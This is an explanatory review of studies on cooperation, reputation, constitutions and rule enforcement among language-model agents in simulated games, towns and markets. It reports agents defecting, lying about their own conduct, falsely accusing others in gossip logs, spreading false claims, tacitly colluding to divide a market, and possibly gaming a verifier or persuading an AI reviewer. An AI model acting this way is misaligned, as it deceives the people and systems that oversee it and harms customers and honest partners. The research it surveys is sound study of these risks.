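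When one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its numbers to the other's grows by about 10 per cent at each step. If the gap lasted, that ratio would grow more than sevenfold in 20 steps. The gap usually changes, because payoffs depend on which models are left. For example, a model that earns its points by exploiting cooperators earns less once the cooperators have gone.

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, and the average fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to at least 0.99. The improvement was largest with repetition, the only one of the three that needs nobody to enforce a promise. In one run, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the mixed population but finished second from last after selection, so a model that does well among weak partners may do badly among strong ones.

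Tewolde and colleagues did not run this test for reputation, because it requires a payoff for each combination of models, and under reputation an agent's partners keep changing and its payoff depends on the whole group. Their finding that competition strengthens cooperation therefore covers only three of the four mechanisms. There is a faint sign that reputation gave cooperators some protection. GPT-4o had the lowest average under every other mechanism but scored slightly above the group average in both versions of reputation. The differences are well within the margin of error.

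Selection can only act on the models included, and none of these six had been built to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave specially trained agents to later work. A market would have to deal with such agents from the start, because anyone who found a profitable way to cheat could copy it.

### Why reputation did so badly

The incentives were strong enough to make defection unprofitable. Suppose everyone is cooperating, one agent defects, and its next three partners see this and defect in return. With an 80 per cent chance of each further round, the defector can expect 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95, rounds of punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gains 1 point from defecting and then loses 1.95 on average. In the Traveller's Dilemma, it gains 1 and loses 5.9, because it loses 3 in each round at the lowest price. In the Trust Game, a partner that keeps the investor's money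 gains 10 and loses 11.7.

On these figures, reputation should have worked best in the Traveller's Dilemma and had the smallest margin in the Trust Game, but it scored 0.04 in the Traveller's Dilemma and 0.67 in the Trust Game. This may be partly because only one of the two players in the Trust Game is tempted to cheat. Its records are probably also easier to interpret. A partner that kept all the money has usually cheated, whereas a seller in the Traveller's Dilemma that asked for 3 may have undercut an honest rival, protected itself against a known cheat, or tried to bring the price back up from 2.

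Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests roughly this explanation. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. A record requires much more of the agent, which has to interpret what its partner did, predict what the partner will do next, and choose a response. In their written reasoning, the models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism.

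The agents also had no agreed norm for judging the records, so two agents could judge the same refusal differently. Tewolde and colleagues did not test a version with a norm built in. They add that free-riding may seem easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors could undermine cooperation across the whole group.

In theory, fuller histories should have helped agents recognise justified refusals. Scores were lower with them, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information became clutter. The evidence for this is weak, because when they varied the length of the records and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller version did better than the simpler one in two of the five settings. Repetition's advantage over reputation was much more consistent. The lowest average payoff under repetition was 1.77, which was still above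 the highest under reputation, 1.54.

The agents used records well when they had no reason to cheat. In the stag hunt, where full cooperation pays 5, the average payoff was 3.67 without a mechanism and 4.96 when agents saw their partner's own history, the highest of any mechanism. Contracts had the smallest effect, with an average of 4.33. In that game, an agent only has to learn from the record whether its partner is likely to cooperate. In a social dilemma, it also has to give up a gain and believe that later partners will treat it better for it.

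Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to the versions tested, not to whole families of mechanisms. Mediation and contracts may have succeeded partly because of the drafting and voting, and reputation might work better if agents could agree on how to interpret a record.

### Judgements in words

Zhu and colleagues built ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), a system in which agents read one another's judgements. Its main test is the donation game from the previous section, in which no two agents meet twice. After each round, the recipient posts a free-text message about the donor to a public log, using one of five tones that range from praise to criticism. Later donors read the log and their own memories before deciding whether to help. Each agent also reviews what has happened so far and makes notes on how to earn more. The instructions describe every agent as self-interested.

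Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, running each scenario five times with a discount factor of 0.99. The table gives the share of decisions in which donors helped when the game had no known end.

| Model | Classed by Zhu and colleagues as | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 0.08 | 0.60 |
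| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | Reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.69 |

Average cooperation across the eight models rose from under 6 per cent to 86 per cent. The three lowest figures in the last column varied considerably between runs. The games were also short. An agent that always helped finished with an image score of 4, so each agent was the donor only four times.

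Gossip also raised payoffs in a second matrix game, an investment scenario and a simulated market. Its effect varied by model. In the second matrix game, DeepSeek's thinking mode again cooperated every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated only 23 per cent of the time.

The two experiments do not show that judgements work where bare histories fail, because they differ in too many other ways. Zhu and colleagues report results for one model at a time, whereas Tewolde and colleagues mixed strong and weak models. A donor also has a simpler choice than a seller in the Traveller's Dilemma. With a discount factor of 0.99, the donor has more to gain from a good reputation than an agent with an 80 per cent chance of another round.

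A test in ALIGN isolates the effect of the messages better. Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no shared convention for what the digits meant. When the agents were told that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a negative one, several models still did worse than with full messages. This supports Tewolde's guess about norms. It also suggests that a ledger of bare scores would lose useful information, since a message can also explain why an agent refused.

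Such a log is vulnerable to agents that lie in it. Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of bad actor. The first was a greedy agent that always defected and never posted. It profited from its first few partners, but the others helped it less and less as its record grew. The second was a pair of attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Agents running stronger models checked the public messages against their own experience and discounted accusations that did not fit.

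That defence depends on the agent having some experience of its own to check against. In a market with thousands of agents, an agent will usually have no first-hand experience of a stranger or of those who vouch for it, and there may be many more than two liars.

In another version of the game, donors could post reports on themselves. Strong reasoning models stayed mostly cooperative and honest. Some weaker models defected but claimed to have helped, and they lost more from this in later rounds than they gained. Most proposals for agent ledgers would require evidence that the reporting agent does not control, rather than rely on self-reports.

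### Starting with some altruists

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), reported similarly high cooperation from a system called RepuNet. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, describe each other's reputations in words and attach a score from −1 to 1. They can pass on gossip, and listeners rate its credibility partly by the gossiper's own reputation. They also choose whom to stay connected to, so an agent with a bad reputation loses partners. Under image scoring and standing rules, by contrast, donors can refuse to help a cheat but can't avoid being paired with it.

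Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in three settings: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary scheme to save electricity, and an investment game in which a trustee promises a share of the returns but can break the promise. In the last five rounds, the cooperation rates were 93, 85 and 98 per cent with RepuNet, and 9, 19 and 17 per cent without it. Results in the prisoner's dilemma were much the same with two other models, Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

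Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet includes altruistic agents from the start. In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma, Ren and colleagues described ten of the twenty agents as rational and self-interested, and the other ten as altruistic and cooperative. A principal in a real market has no reason to describe its agent as altruistic and cooperative.

Altruism alone can't explain the result, because cooperation collapsed in the comparison runs, which used the same kinds of agents. The self-interested agents also seem to have cooperated. If all twenty agents made the same number of choices, the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86 per cent of the time to bring the overall rate to 93 per cent, even if the altruists always cooperated. The true figure could be lower, because RepuNet isolates defectors, who may then make fewer of the choices counted in that rate.

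The altruists may still have mattered at the beginning. If everyone defects in the first round, nobody has a good reputation, and selfish agents have no evidence that cooperation will be rewarded. Ten agents inclined to cooperate would supply that evidence. ALIGN shows that some models can start cooperating without such help, since all its agents were self-interested.

Gossip added little to cooperation in RepuNet. When Ren and colleagues removed it, so that agents judged each other only by direct dealings, cooperation was still 90, 81 and 96 per cent. In ALIGN, gossip accounted for nearly all the gain in cooperation. The results probably differ because RepuNet's agents could keep dealing with partners they had already tried, while ALIGN's agents never met the same partner twice. A public ledger would therefore matter most for one-off trades between strangers, and less in a small market where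 the same agents keep meeting.

Agents may also be reluctant to report misconduct. About 90 per cent of the gossip in the electricity scheme was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. Most agents were taking part in the scheme by then, so there was more to praise than to criticise. But Zhu and colleagues found that chat models mostly posted neutral comments even when donors defected, while reasoning models mostly criticised them. A ledger that relies on agents' own reports would need victims who are willing to complain, as the medieval law merchant did.

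Language models played a donation game in an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Tewolde and colleagues note that each model played only with copies of itself, and that an agent saw only the last round of its partner and of earlier players in the chain. Zhu and colleagues also criticize the game for having a known end, which left selfish agents no equilibrium in which to cooperate, and for giving agents central access to information about others' dealings. The second criticism matters to Zhu and colleagues because they want a system without a central observer, but it doesn't apply to a public ledger, which would provide such access by design.

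### Does stronger reasoning make agents less cooperative?

Two studies from 2025 suggest that language models cooperate less when they are optimised for stronger reasoning. Tewolde reports that Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* found this effect in social dilemmas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that reasoning models become free riders in repeated public goods games. If this were a general tendency, agents would become harder to govern as developers improved their reasoning.

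Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives. In their donation game, these models refused to help when nobody could learn what they had done. They also mostly refused when the game had a known end, even if agents could gossip. They helped when the game was open-ended and agents could gossip, and generally helped more as the discount factor rose. Some chat models kept helping in the games with a known end, where a selfish agent should refuse. If Zhu and colleagues are right, the earlier studies may have tested reasoning models in situations where cooperating did not benefit them.

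The claim best fits DeepSeek's thinking mode and o4-mini, the two clearest reasoning models in the table, which never helped without gossip and almost always helped with it. The other two models in that group, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, reached only about 70 per cent with gossip. The labels are also questionable, because Tewolde and colleagues count a smaller Qwen3 Instruct model as non-reasoning. Under the table's labels, the reasoning models averaged 85 per cent with gossip and the chat models 87 per cent, so the groups differ in how they behave when cooperation is not in their interest.

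Testing the same model with and without reasoning is fairer than comparing two different models, which differ in much more than reasoning. Switching reasoning on changed little for either DeepSeek-V3.1 or Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek-V3.1 never helped without gossip in either mode. With gossip, it helped 94 per cent of the time without reasoning and 100 per cent with it. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.65 without reasoning and 0.63 with it under repetition, and 0.85 and 0.87 under mediation.

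Tewolde and colleagues also found that the newer models without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B, defected in single games as the reasoning models did. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models. If so, chat models may no longer be more cooperative than reasoning models, and principals could not avoid defection by choosing a model that reasons less.

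Responding to incentives does not guarantee cooperation either. Under a reputation mechanism, an agent that reasons perfectly will still defect if it expects everyone else to. With reasoning on, Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.28 when it saw its partners' own histories. The scores alone don't show whether it misunderstood the mechanism or correctly expected its partners to defect.

By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released considerably stronger models than the ones tested in these studies. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the other models in *CoopEval* from 2025. To save money, Tewolde and colleagues limited the reasoning of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the smaller Gemini model. ALIGN and RepuNet mostly used even cheaper or older models. The results so far give some reason to expect that stronger models would handle the mechanisms better. Under mediation, GPT-4o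 scored 0.24, while GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini scored between 0.76 and 0.87. But a stronger model might also be better at drafting a contract that favours its own principal, or at finding partners too weak to notice.

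## What would a constitution for AI agents have to specify?

Agents that can see each other's records still have to agree on how to judge those records, and a constitution is one way to settle this in advance. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), the rules of an agent society define which actions agents may take, what information they can see, how conflicts are decided, and what follows from a violation. A working constitution also has to specify who may join and how members can change the text. Computer scientists have already worked on most of these problems for robots and auction software, and communities that share fisheries and irrigation canals have dealt with them for much longer.

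### Older models

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, asked which rules a designer could fix in advance so that programs by different authors would work side by side. They began with mobile robots. Their social laws restrict what each agent may do so that every agent can still reach its own goals. For example, if all the robots in a warehouse keep to the right, each loses a little freedom but they avoid head-on collisions. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, proposed choosing, among the laws that work, the one that restricts agents least. An agent whose goals or abilities change can then adjust without disturbing the others.

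This theory assumed that agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. Keeping to the right needs no enforcement, because a robot on the wrong side would damage itself too in a collision, but the payment agent's duty to run slow checks does, because the agent benefits from skipping them.

Electronic institutions, which Esteva, Sierra and colleagues formalized in 2001, put software between agents and the actions they want to take. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues) explains the idea with a Spanish fish market. The market is divided into "scenes", such as delivering the fish, registering buyers, the auction and payment, and rules set how agents may move between them. An agent enters each scene in a role, such as buyer or seller, which determines the messages it can send. Agents can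 act only through these messages, so a bid from an agent that never registered has no effect, and the rules can be enforced without knowing how any agent makes its decisions.

Under a social law, an agent may do anything the law does not forbid, whereas in an electronic institution it can do only what the designers provided for. The second approach is safer, but it works less well for language-model agents because they negotiate in free text, and a message of a permitted type can still contain a threat or an offer to buy a vote.

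The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared resources, and in 1990 she published eight design principles drawn from the communities that had lasted. *AgentCity* uses these principles to test its own design. The table applies them to agents from several firms that share a fixed amount of computing time.

| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean for a shared computing budget |
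|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list shows who belongs to the pool and how many hours it has |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Allotments depend on how much computing the members need and the pool can supply |
| Collective choice | Those who have to follow the rules can vote on them |
| Monitoring | A log shows who used how much |
| Graduated sanctions | A first breach costs little and repeated breaches cost more |
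| Conflict resolution | Members can get a dispute decided quickly and cheaply |
| Right to self-govern | Outside authorities let the pool make its own rules |
| Nested enterprises | The pool's rules fit within those of the data centre and the state |

Laboratory experiments with people support some of this. In those cited by *AgentCity*, groups sharing a resource reached 37 per cent efficiency when they could not communicate, and 97 to 100 per cent when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions. But the people in Ostrom's communities could not easily move away. A software agent can leave at once and may return under another name, so its constitution depends much more on the first principle.

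### What the text must contain

A constitution must first specify who counts as a member, because every later rule depends on it. With software, the member could be the running agent, the model underneath it, or the principal. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of ten language-model agents for 15 days under a constitution of five articles. Under one article, an agent may rename itself or split into copies, but it remains responsible for its earlier acts unless the agents agree otherwise. A constitution should also cover registration, any bond required to join, and the unpaid debts of members who leave, since a cheat could otherwise escape its debts by resigning. *Governance by Design* also proposes dividing members into classes with different rights, such as agents' principals, publishers of software skills and operators of the platform.

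The constitution has to assign roles and powers, mainly so that whoever does a job does not also certify it. In *AgentCity*, ordinary members propose rules, vote and compete for work. Four "clerk" agents register members, run debates, publish performance data and turn approved proposals into code, but they cannot vote or hold stakes. Each ordinary agent has one vote, and a proposal needs five sponsors. A firm with five agents could therefore sponsor a proposal by itself, unless sponsors are also counted by principal.

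A constitution for AI agents has to require some acts as well as forbid others. The law merchant depended on victims to complain and traders to consult the judge, and an agent market would need its members to keep logs and answer questions. Duties can also conflict with other rules. In *Emergence World*, the second article makes silence a violation of civic duty, while the third permits silence but condemns "stagnation", so an agent that says nothing violates the second article and can cite the third in its defence.

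A constitution needs rules of evidence because a plausible accusation can be wrong. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag deception in the agents' logs, then compared its flags with the records of payments and votes. In the town that mixed models from four companies, 12 of the 28 flags were right according to these records, seven were wrong, and nine could not be determined. Some of the mistaken flags across the towns fell on agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire, so a market that relied on these flags alone would have punished honest witnesses. *AgentCity* requires each agent to submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its work log before anyone evaluates the job, so that any later change can be detected. Software then checks results that have one exact answer, several agents repeat high-value tasks, and people examine contested results.

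Somebody has to judge the evidence, and that person or program should have no stake in the verdict. *AgentCity* requires at least five human adjudicators for a decision and bars anyone with ties to a participating agent. Its sanctions rise from a warning to the loss of a deposit and then to a freeze on the agent. They fall on the principal, who has money and a legal identity. Starting with a warning limits the damage from wrong verdicts, which can undo cooperation by punishing honest agents, as the theory of reputation showed.

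An appeal gives an accused agent a chance to correct a mistaken ruling. Offenders also need a way to restore their standing, because an agent that can never do so has little reason to behave well while it remains in the market. The constitution should therefore state what an offender has to do to regain its standing, and by when.

The constitution also has to rank conflicting instructions. Ranking its own rules is simple. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), for example, every rule has a priority level, and agents follow the highest-ranking rule that applies. Ranking is harder when instructions also come from outside authorities. Suppose the importer tells its purchasing agent to pay a supplier at once, the market requires a check of the account first, and a trade embargo forbids the payment. The embargo has to take precedence over both, because a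 private agreement cannot release anyone from the law. The market's rule has to outrank the importer's instruction, or it would bind only those agents whose principals agreed with it.

*Governance by Design* would nevertheless guarantee human principals the authority to override. That authority is compatible with binding rules if it is only a power to stop the agent. The importer could then order its agent to halt or withdraw, but not to skip the check. When the laws of two countries conflict, the agent may have no lawful way to finish the job, and the safest rule is probably that it stops and asks a person.

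### Blocking, punishing and amending

A constitution can make a forbidden act technically impossible (regimentation) or leave it possible and punish it afterwards (enforcement). For example, a scheduler could block any job that would exceed an agent's allotment of hours, or the constitution could impose a fine for exceeding it. Neither method provides a way to change the allotment, so the constitution also needs rules for changing rules.

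Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, illustrates all of these with an imagined office building. On a summer afternoon, an agent for the electricity grid offers to pay the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts for two hours. The building operator's agent has 60 seconds to commit. It proposes a cut of 150 kilowatts instead, because the payment rises with the reduction, and plans to do this by cooling the building less.

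Two limits protect the people inside. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26 degrees, and the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in return for compensation. A higher rule sets an absolute ceiling of 28 degrees. Every command must pass a verifier, a program with a simplified physical model of the building. The verifier predicts that the plan would bring the top floor to 27.5 degrees, give or take one degree. The worst case of 28.5 exceeds the ceiling, so the verifier rejects the plan four seconds after receiving it and returns its reasons. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building beforehand and cut demand by only 120 kilowatts. The verifier accepts this plan because it predicts 26.9 degrees, or 27.9 at worst.

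A fine would have come after the tenants had endured the heat. Ghoroghi recommends regimentation for limits like this one, where the harm is immediate, falls on people who cannot renegotiate, and can be predicted in time to prevent it. The building's carbon account is left to enforcement after the fact, because one afternoon's emissions are small and hard to forecast. Auditors would later compare the account with meter readings, and persistent overuse would damage the operator's reputation and could lead to exclusion. Because the verifier can be wrong, an operator can appeal to human auditors, who would examine the verifier's past errors and could award compensation.

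The tenants' agent can relax the ordinary temperature limit by consenting on the record, but changing the ceiling requires notice, consent from every class of party and approval by a person. Ghoroghi calls rules like the ceiling entrenched, and makes entrenchment part of his definition of a constitution. He borrows the reasoning from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1962 that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on rules while they do not know which side of a future dispute they will be on. Entrenchment protects that agreement once they do know, but it also gives each class of party a veto, which could preserve a bad rule.

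*Emergence World* did not have this separation. Constitutional amendments and ordinary proposals both needed 70 per cent approval. In the town where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents added 32 articles to the original five in 15 days, and 98 per cent of all votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping. The mixed town added 15 articles and the Gemini town 12, while the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns added none before their agents died out. These figures come from one representative run of each town. The effect of a threshold also depends on population size. The mixed town ended with three survivors, so 70 per cent approval would have required all three to agree.

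*Internal vs. External* (2026) asks agents to justify each rule they want to add, change or repeal, which might discourage some needless articles. Agents also have to know which text is in force. In the mixed town, one agent announced that Article 15 was active although the vote had rejected it. The same town passed a proposal to create a new member and marked it as implemented, but the new agent never appeared. *AgentCity* guards against such mismatches with a program that compares each setting in the approved proposal to the code that will carry it out and rejects the code if they differ.

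### Three recent designs

*AgentCity* has three levels of rules, all written as smart contracts on a blockchain. People write the top level, which sets the economy's purpose and hard limits. In the current version, they also write the second level, which sets the procedures. Agents write only the third. They divide a large goal into tasks and vote on budgets, deadlines and quality standards. They cannot change how the system evaluates them, including the default weights it uses to choose between bids, which are 60 per cent for quality and 40 per cent for price.

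In *AgentCity*, a rule can pass only if at least 60 per cent of the agents take part and rank all the options. The option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons becomes the rule if it passes an automatic check of its budget, feasibility, separation of powers and internal consistency. A proposal that fails the check cannot take effect, so *AgentCity* applies regimentation to law-making itself. However, the check does not test for fairness, so an unfair rule could still pass. *AgentCity* also concedes that no such voting system is immune to strategic voting, and claims only to make manipulation harder.

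*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* divides power in much the same way. One branch sets the terms of a job, another carries it out in secure hardware, and a third checks the result before releasing it and refers disputes to a judicial body. The paper's main contribution here is an argument about when such a system needs a blockchain. A single company can keep its rules and records in an ordinary database. A few firms with contracts between them can share a database if they trust whoever runs it. The paper argues that thousands of pseudonymous agents need a public blockchain, because no participant has reason to trust another's records.

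That conclusion depends heavily on pseudonymity. If every agent had to be registered to a verified owner, as *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes, the market would look more like the group of known firms, for which the paper calls a blockchain advantageous but not strictly necessary. A blockchain also cannot show that an entry was true when it was recorded. It could prove that the payment agent recorded a check of the supplier's account, but not that the agent performed the check properly.

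| | *AgentCity* | *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* | Ghoroghi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | People set the framework, agents the terms of each task | A legislative branch, separate from the agents that do the work | The parties, with a harder procedure for entrenched rules |
| What can block an act | Smart contracts and automatic freezes | Smart contracts and checks before release | A physical model between the agents and the equipment |
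| Who hears disputes | A panel of people | A judicial body under human governance | Human auditors |
| Evidence so far | Pilots with five agents | A case study on paper | One worked example |

None of the three has yet shown that its constitution works. *AgentCity* plans 40 runs with 200 agents each to compare no rules, rules in the agents' instructions, rules in smart contracts, and the full system with economic incentives. It specifies in advance which results would count against it, but does not report any from these runs. Its pilots used mock contracts and showed only that the experiment was feasible. Even the full experiment would replace the human judges with fixed decision rules, which are more consistent than people are likely to be.

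*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* describes how its system would handle an international financial settlement, but this is only a design. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its author belongs to the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and token the design uses. Ghoroghi calls his example deliberately limited. The one-degree margin of error is illustrative, and he notes that real models of this kind often have larger ones. With a margin of 1.2 degrees, the verifier would have rejected the second plan too.

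### A sample constitution

Suppose twenty agents from several firms share 1,000 hours of computing time a day. Each agent is allotted 40 hours, and the remaining 200 form a reserve for urgent work. A short constitution for this pool might read as follows.

1. Members. An agent joins when its principal accepts these rules, registers it under a verified legal name and deposits a bond of 500 credits. Copies of an agent share its allotment and its record. A member may leave once it has repaid what it owes.
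2. Roles. The scheduler, a program, assigns hours and keeps a log that all members can read. The reviewer, an AI agent independent of the members, decides reports of misconduct. A panel of three people with no ties to the parties hears appeals.
3. Allotments. Each member may use 40 hours a day. The scheduler stops any job that would exceed this.
4. Reserve. A member may draw on the reserve for a job that is due within 24 hours and that it could not reasonably have fitted into its own allotment. It must keep proof of the deadline.
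5. Evidence. The log settles how many hours a member used, unless someone proves a fault in it. An accusation alone proves nothing.
6. Decisions. Any member may report a breach within seven days. The reviewer hears the accused member and gives written reasons within two days.
7. Sanctions. After a first breach, the member repays the hours, which go to members that went short. After a second breach before the first is settled, it repays double and loses access to the reserve for 30 days. After a third, it forfeits half its bond and the pool suspends it for 30 days.
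8. Appeal. A member may appeal within two days, and the sanction waits for the panel's decision. The log shows any correction beside the original finding.
9. Restoration. A breach is settled once the member has completed the sanction and gone 30 days without another breach.
10. Amendment. Each principal has one vote, however many agents it runs. A majority of 60 per cent can change the numbers in Rules 3, 4 and 7. Any other change needs 80 per cent and the panel's consent. No change applies to past conduct.
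11. Precedence. The law comes before these rules, and these rules come before a principal's instructions. A principal may always order its agent to stop.

One Tuesday afternoon, a logistics firm's agent has used up its 40 hours. It requests 30 more from the reserve to finish a delivery plan due at noon on Wednesday. The scheduler can check only that the deadline is less than 24 hours away, so it grants the request. That leaves 20 hours in the reserve. A translation firm's agent then asks for 40 hours, gets 20 and misses its own deadline. It reports the logistics agent.

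The reviewer confirms the 30 hours from the log and asks for proof of the deadline. The logistics agent produces its client's order, which is genuine but dated the previous Friday. According to the log, the agent left 15 hours of its allotment unused on Saturday and another 15 on Sunday. The reviewer concludes that the agent could have done the job over the weekend and orders it to give back 30 hours.

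The logistics agent appeals. It shows the panel a file-transfer record proving that the client sent the necessary data only on Monday night, so the weekend hours were no use. But the panel also sees that on Tuesday the agent spent 20 of its 40 hours on routine reports that were not due until Friday. If it had postponed those, it would have needed only 10 hours from the reserve. The panel upholds the breach but reduces the repayment to 20 hours.

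The logistics agent gives up five hours a day for four days, and the scheduler passes them to the translation agent. This replaces the 20 hours, but the rules provide no damages for the missed deadline. After 30 more days without a breach, the matter is marked as settled in the log. If the logistics agent misuses the reserve after that, it starts again from the first step.

### Precise rules and broad ones

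The scheduler can apply the 40-hour limit by itself, and every member can predict how it will do so. The reserve rule depends on what an agent could "reasonably" have done, and settling one case took a reviewer, a panel and two extra documents.

Precise rules take less work to apply but are easier to exploit. The sanction for a first breach is to return exactly what the member took, so an agent gains by cheating whenever some breaches go undetected. An agent that is caught can wait until the breach is settled, then cheat again and face the same sanction. Requiring agents to return more than they took would make up for the undetected breaches, but it would penalize an honest agent that had misjudged its schedule just as much.

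Technical limits encourage the same behaviour. Ghoroghi warns that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it for control, and that this applies to a verifier whose margins of error the agents know. The operator's second plan came within a tenth of a degree of the ceiling. An agent that could test thousands of plans would tend to find those in which the model underestimates the heat, because they pay well and still pass the verifier's check.

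A broad rule against "abusing the reserve" would cover schemes nobody had thought of, but members would find it harder to know in advance what it forbids. *Emergence World* shows that even a familiar word like "deception" can be unclear. Agents in the Claude town deliberately spread false claims as declared experiments, in keeping with articles they had passed on testing beliefs. Akkil and colleagues counted 11 such messages separately because they could not say whether a sanctioned experiment was a violation. Their paper also lists deception among the explicit prohibitions in one place and among acts that break no explicit rule in another.

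How a broad rule is applied also depends on the reviewer. Two reviewers may disagree about what is reasonable, so agents could again end up following different norms. If the reviewer is a language model, a clever agent may persuade it to interpret the rule in the agent's favour. Human reviewers are harder to replace in such cases, but a panel of three could not hear thousands of disputes a day.

A pool like this one would probably work best with a precise limit on ordinary use and a broad rule for exceptions, with published reasons for each decision. Members could then turn a common finding into a precise rule, for example that an agent must postpone routine work before it draws on the reserve. *Governance by Design* would require a review of the constitution after every incident, which would give members a regular occasion to add such rules. In a busy market, a review after every minor breach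 would be too much, so the constitution would have to define which incidents are serious enough to require one.

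## Do agents obey written rules, and what does enforcement add?

Two experiments from early 2026 seem to conflict on whether written rules change how language-model agents behave. In a simulated market, a written ban on collusion made almost no difference until a program began fining offenders. In a simulated settlement where nobody enforced the rules, better rules more than doubled the agents' score.

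### A ban on dividing up a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms each sell two products, A and B. The price of each product is 100 minus half the firms' combined output of it. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while Firm 2's costs are reversed.

If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Prices settle at about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If they instead divide the market, with each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Customers pay more, which is why competition law treats such arrangements as harmful. Either firm could earn another 200 in the short run by selling 20 units of its rival's product, so the firms themselves face a social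 dilemma.

A language model ran each firm. The prompt contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of the last 30 rounds and the model's own notes. The firms could not exchange messages. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of themselves and against each of the other two, which made six configurations. Each configuration ran 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime.

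The first regime had no rules. In the second, the prompt included a written ban on coordinating output, specialising in one product while ceding the other, and restricting output to raise prices. It also warned that someone might be monitoring the firms but set no penalties.

The third regime used a governance graph, the enforced public list of standings and sanctions mentioned in the first section. A firm starts as active and can be warned, then fined, then suspended.

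A monitoring program checked the firms' outputs for four patterns: sharp changes by both firms in the same direction, outputs that stayed unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and one firm concentrating on a single product. It used fixed thresholds and no language model. A second program applied whatever step the graph prescribed and logged it. Fines were 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200. A suspended firm could sell nothing for a fixed number of rounds. After two rounds of good conduct, a firm received a credit it could use to lower a fine by one level. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own and its rival's standing, with instructions on how to recover.

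Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing it with the competitive outcome, in which a firm puts about 64 per cent of its output into its cheaper product. A run counted as severe if either firm put more than about 84 per cent into one product or one firm dominated a product strongly enough.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
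|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Without rules, the more specialised firm in each run put an average of about 82 per cent of its output into one product, compared with 81 per cent under the ban and 67 per cent under the governance graph. The ban lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself. The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations.

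The written penalties alone did not make firms comply. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

### Was it the fines?

Besides announcing penalties, the notices listed the patterns under watch, included instructions to diversify across products, and showed each firm's standing every round. Firms under the written ban got no such feedback. Testing the notices without fines would have separated the two effects, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no results from such a test. They also tried several versions of the governance graph in this market and discarded those that failed to reduce severe collusion, whereas they used only one wording of the ban. A ban chosen the same way might have done better.

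Two of the four patterns that triggered fines, specialisation and dominance, were also the measures used to score the runs, so if firms responded to the fines at all, the scores were likely to improve.

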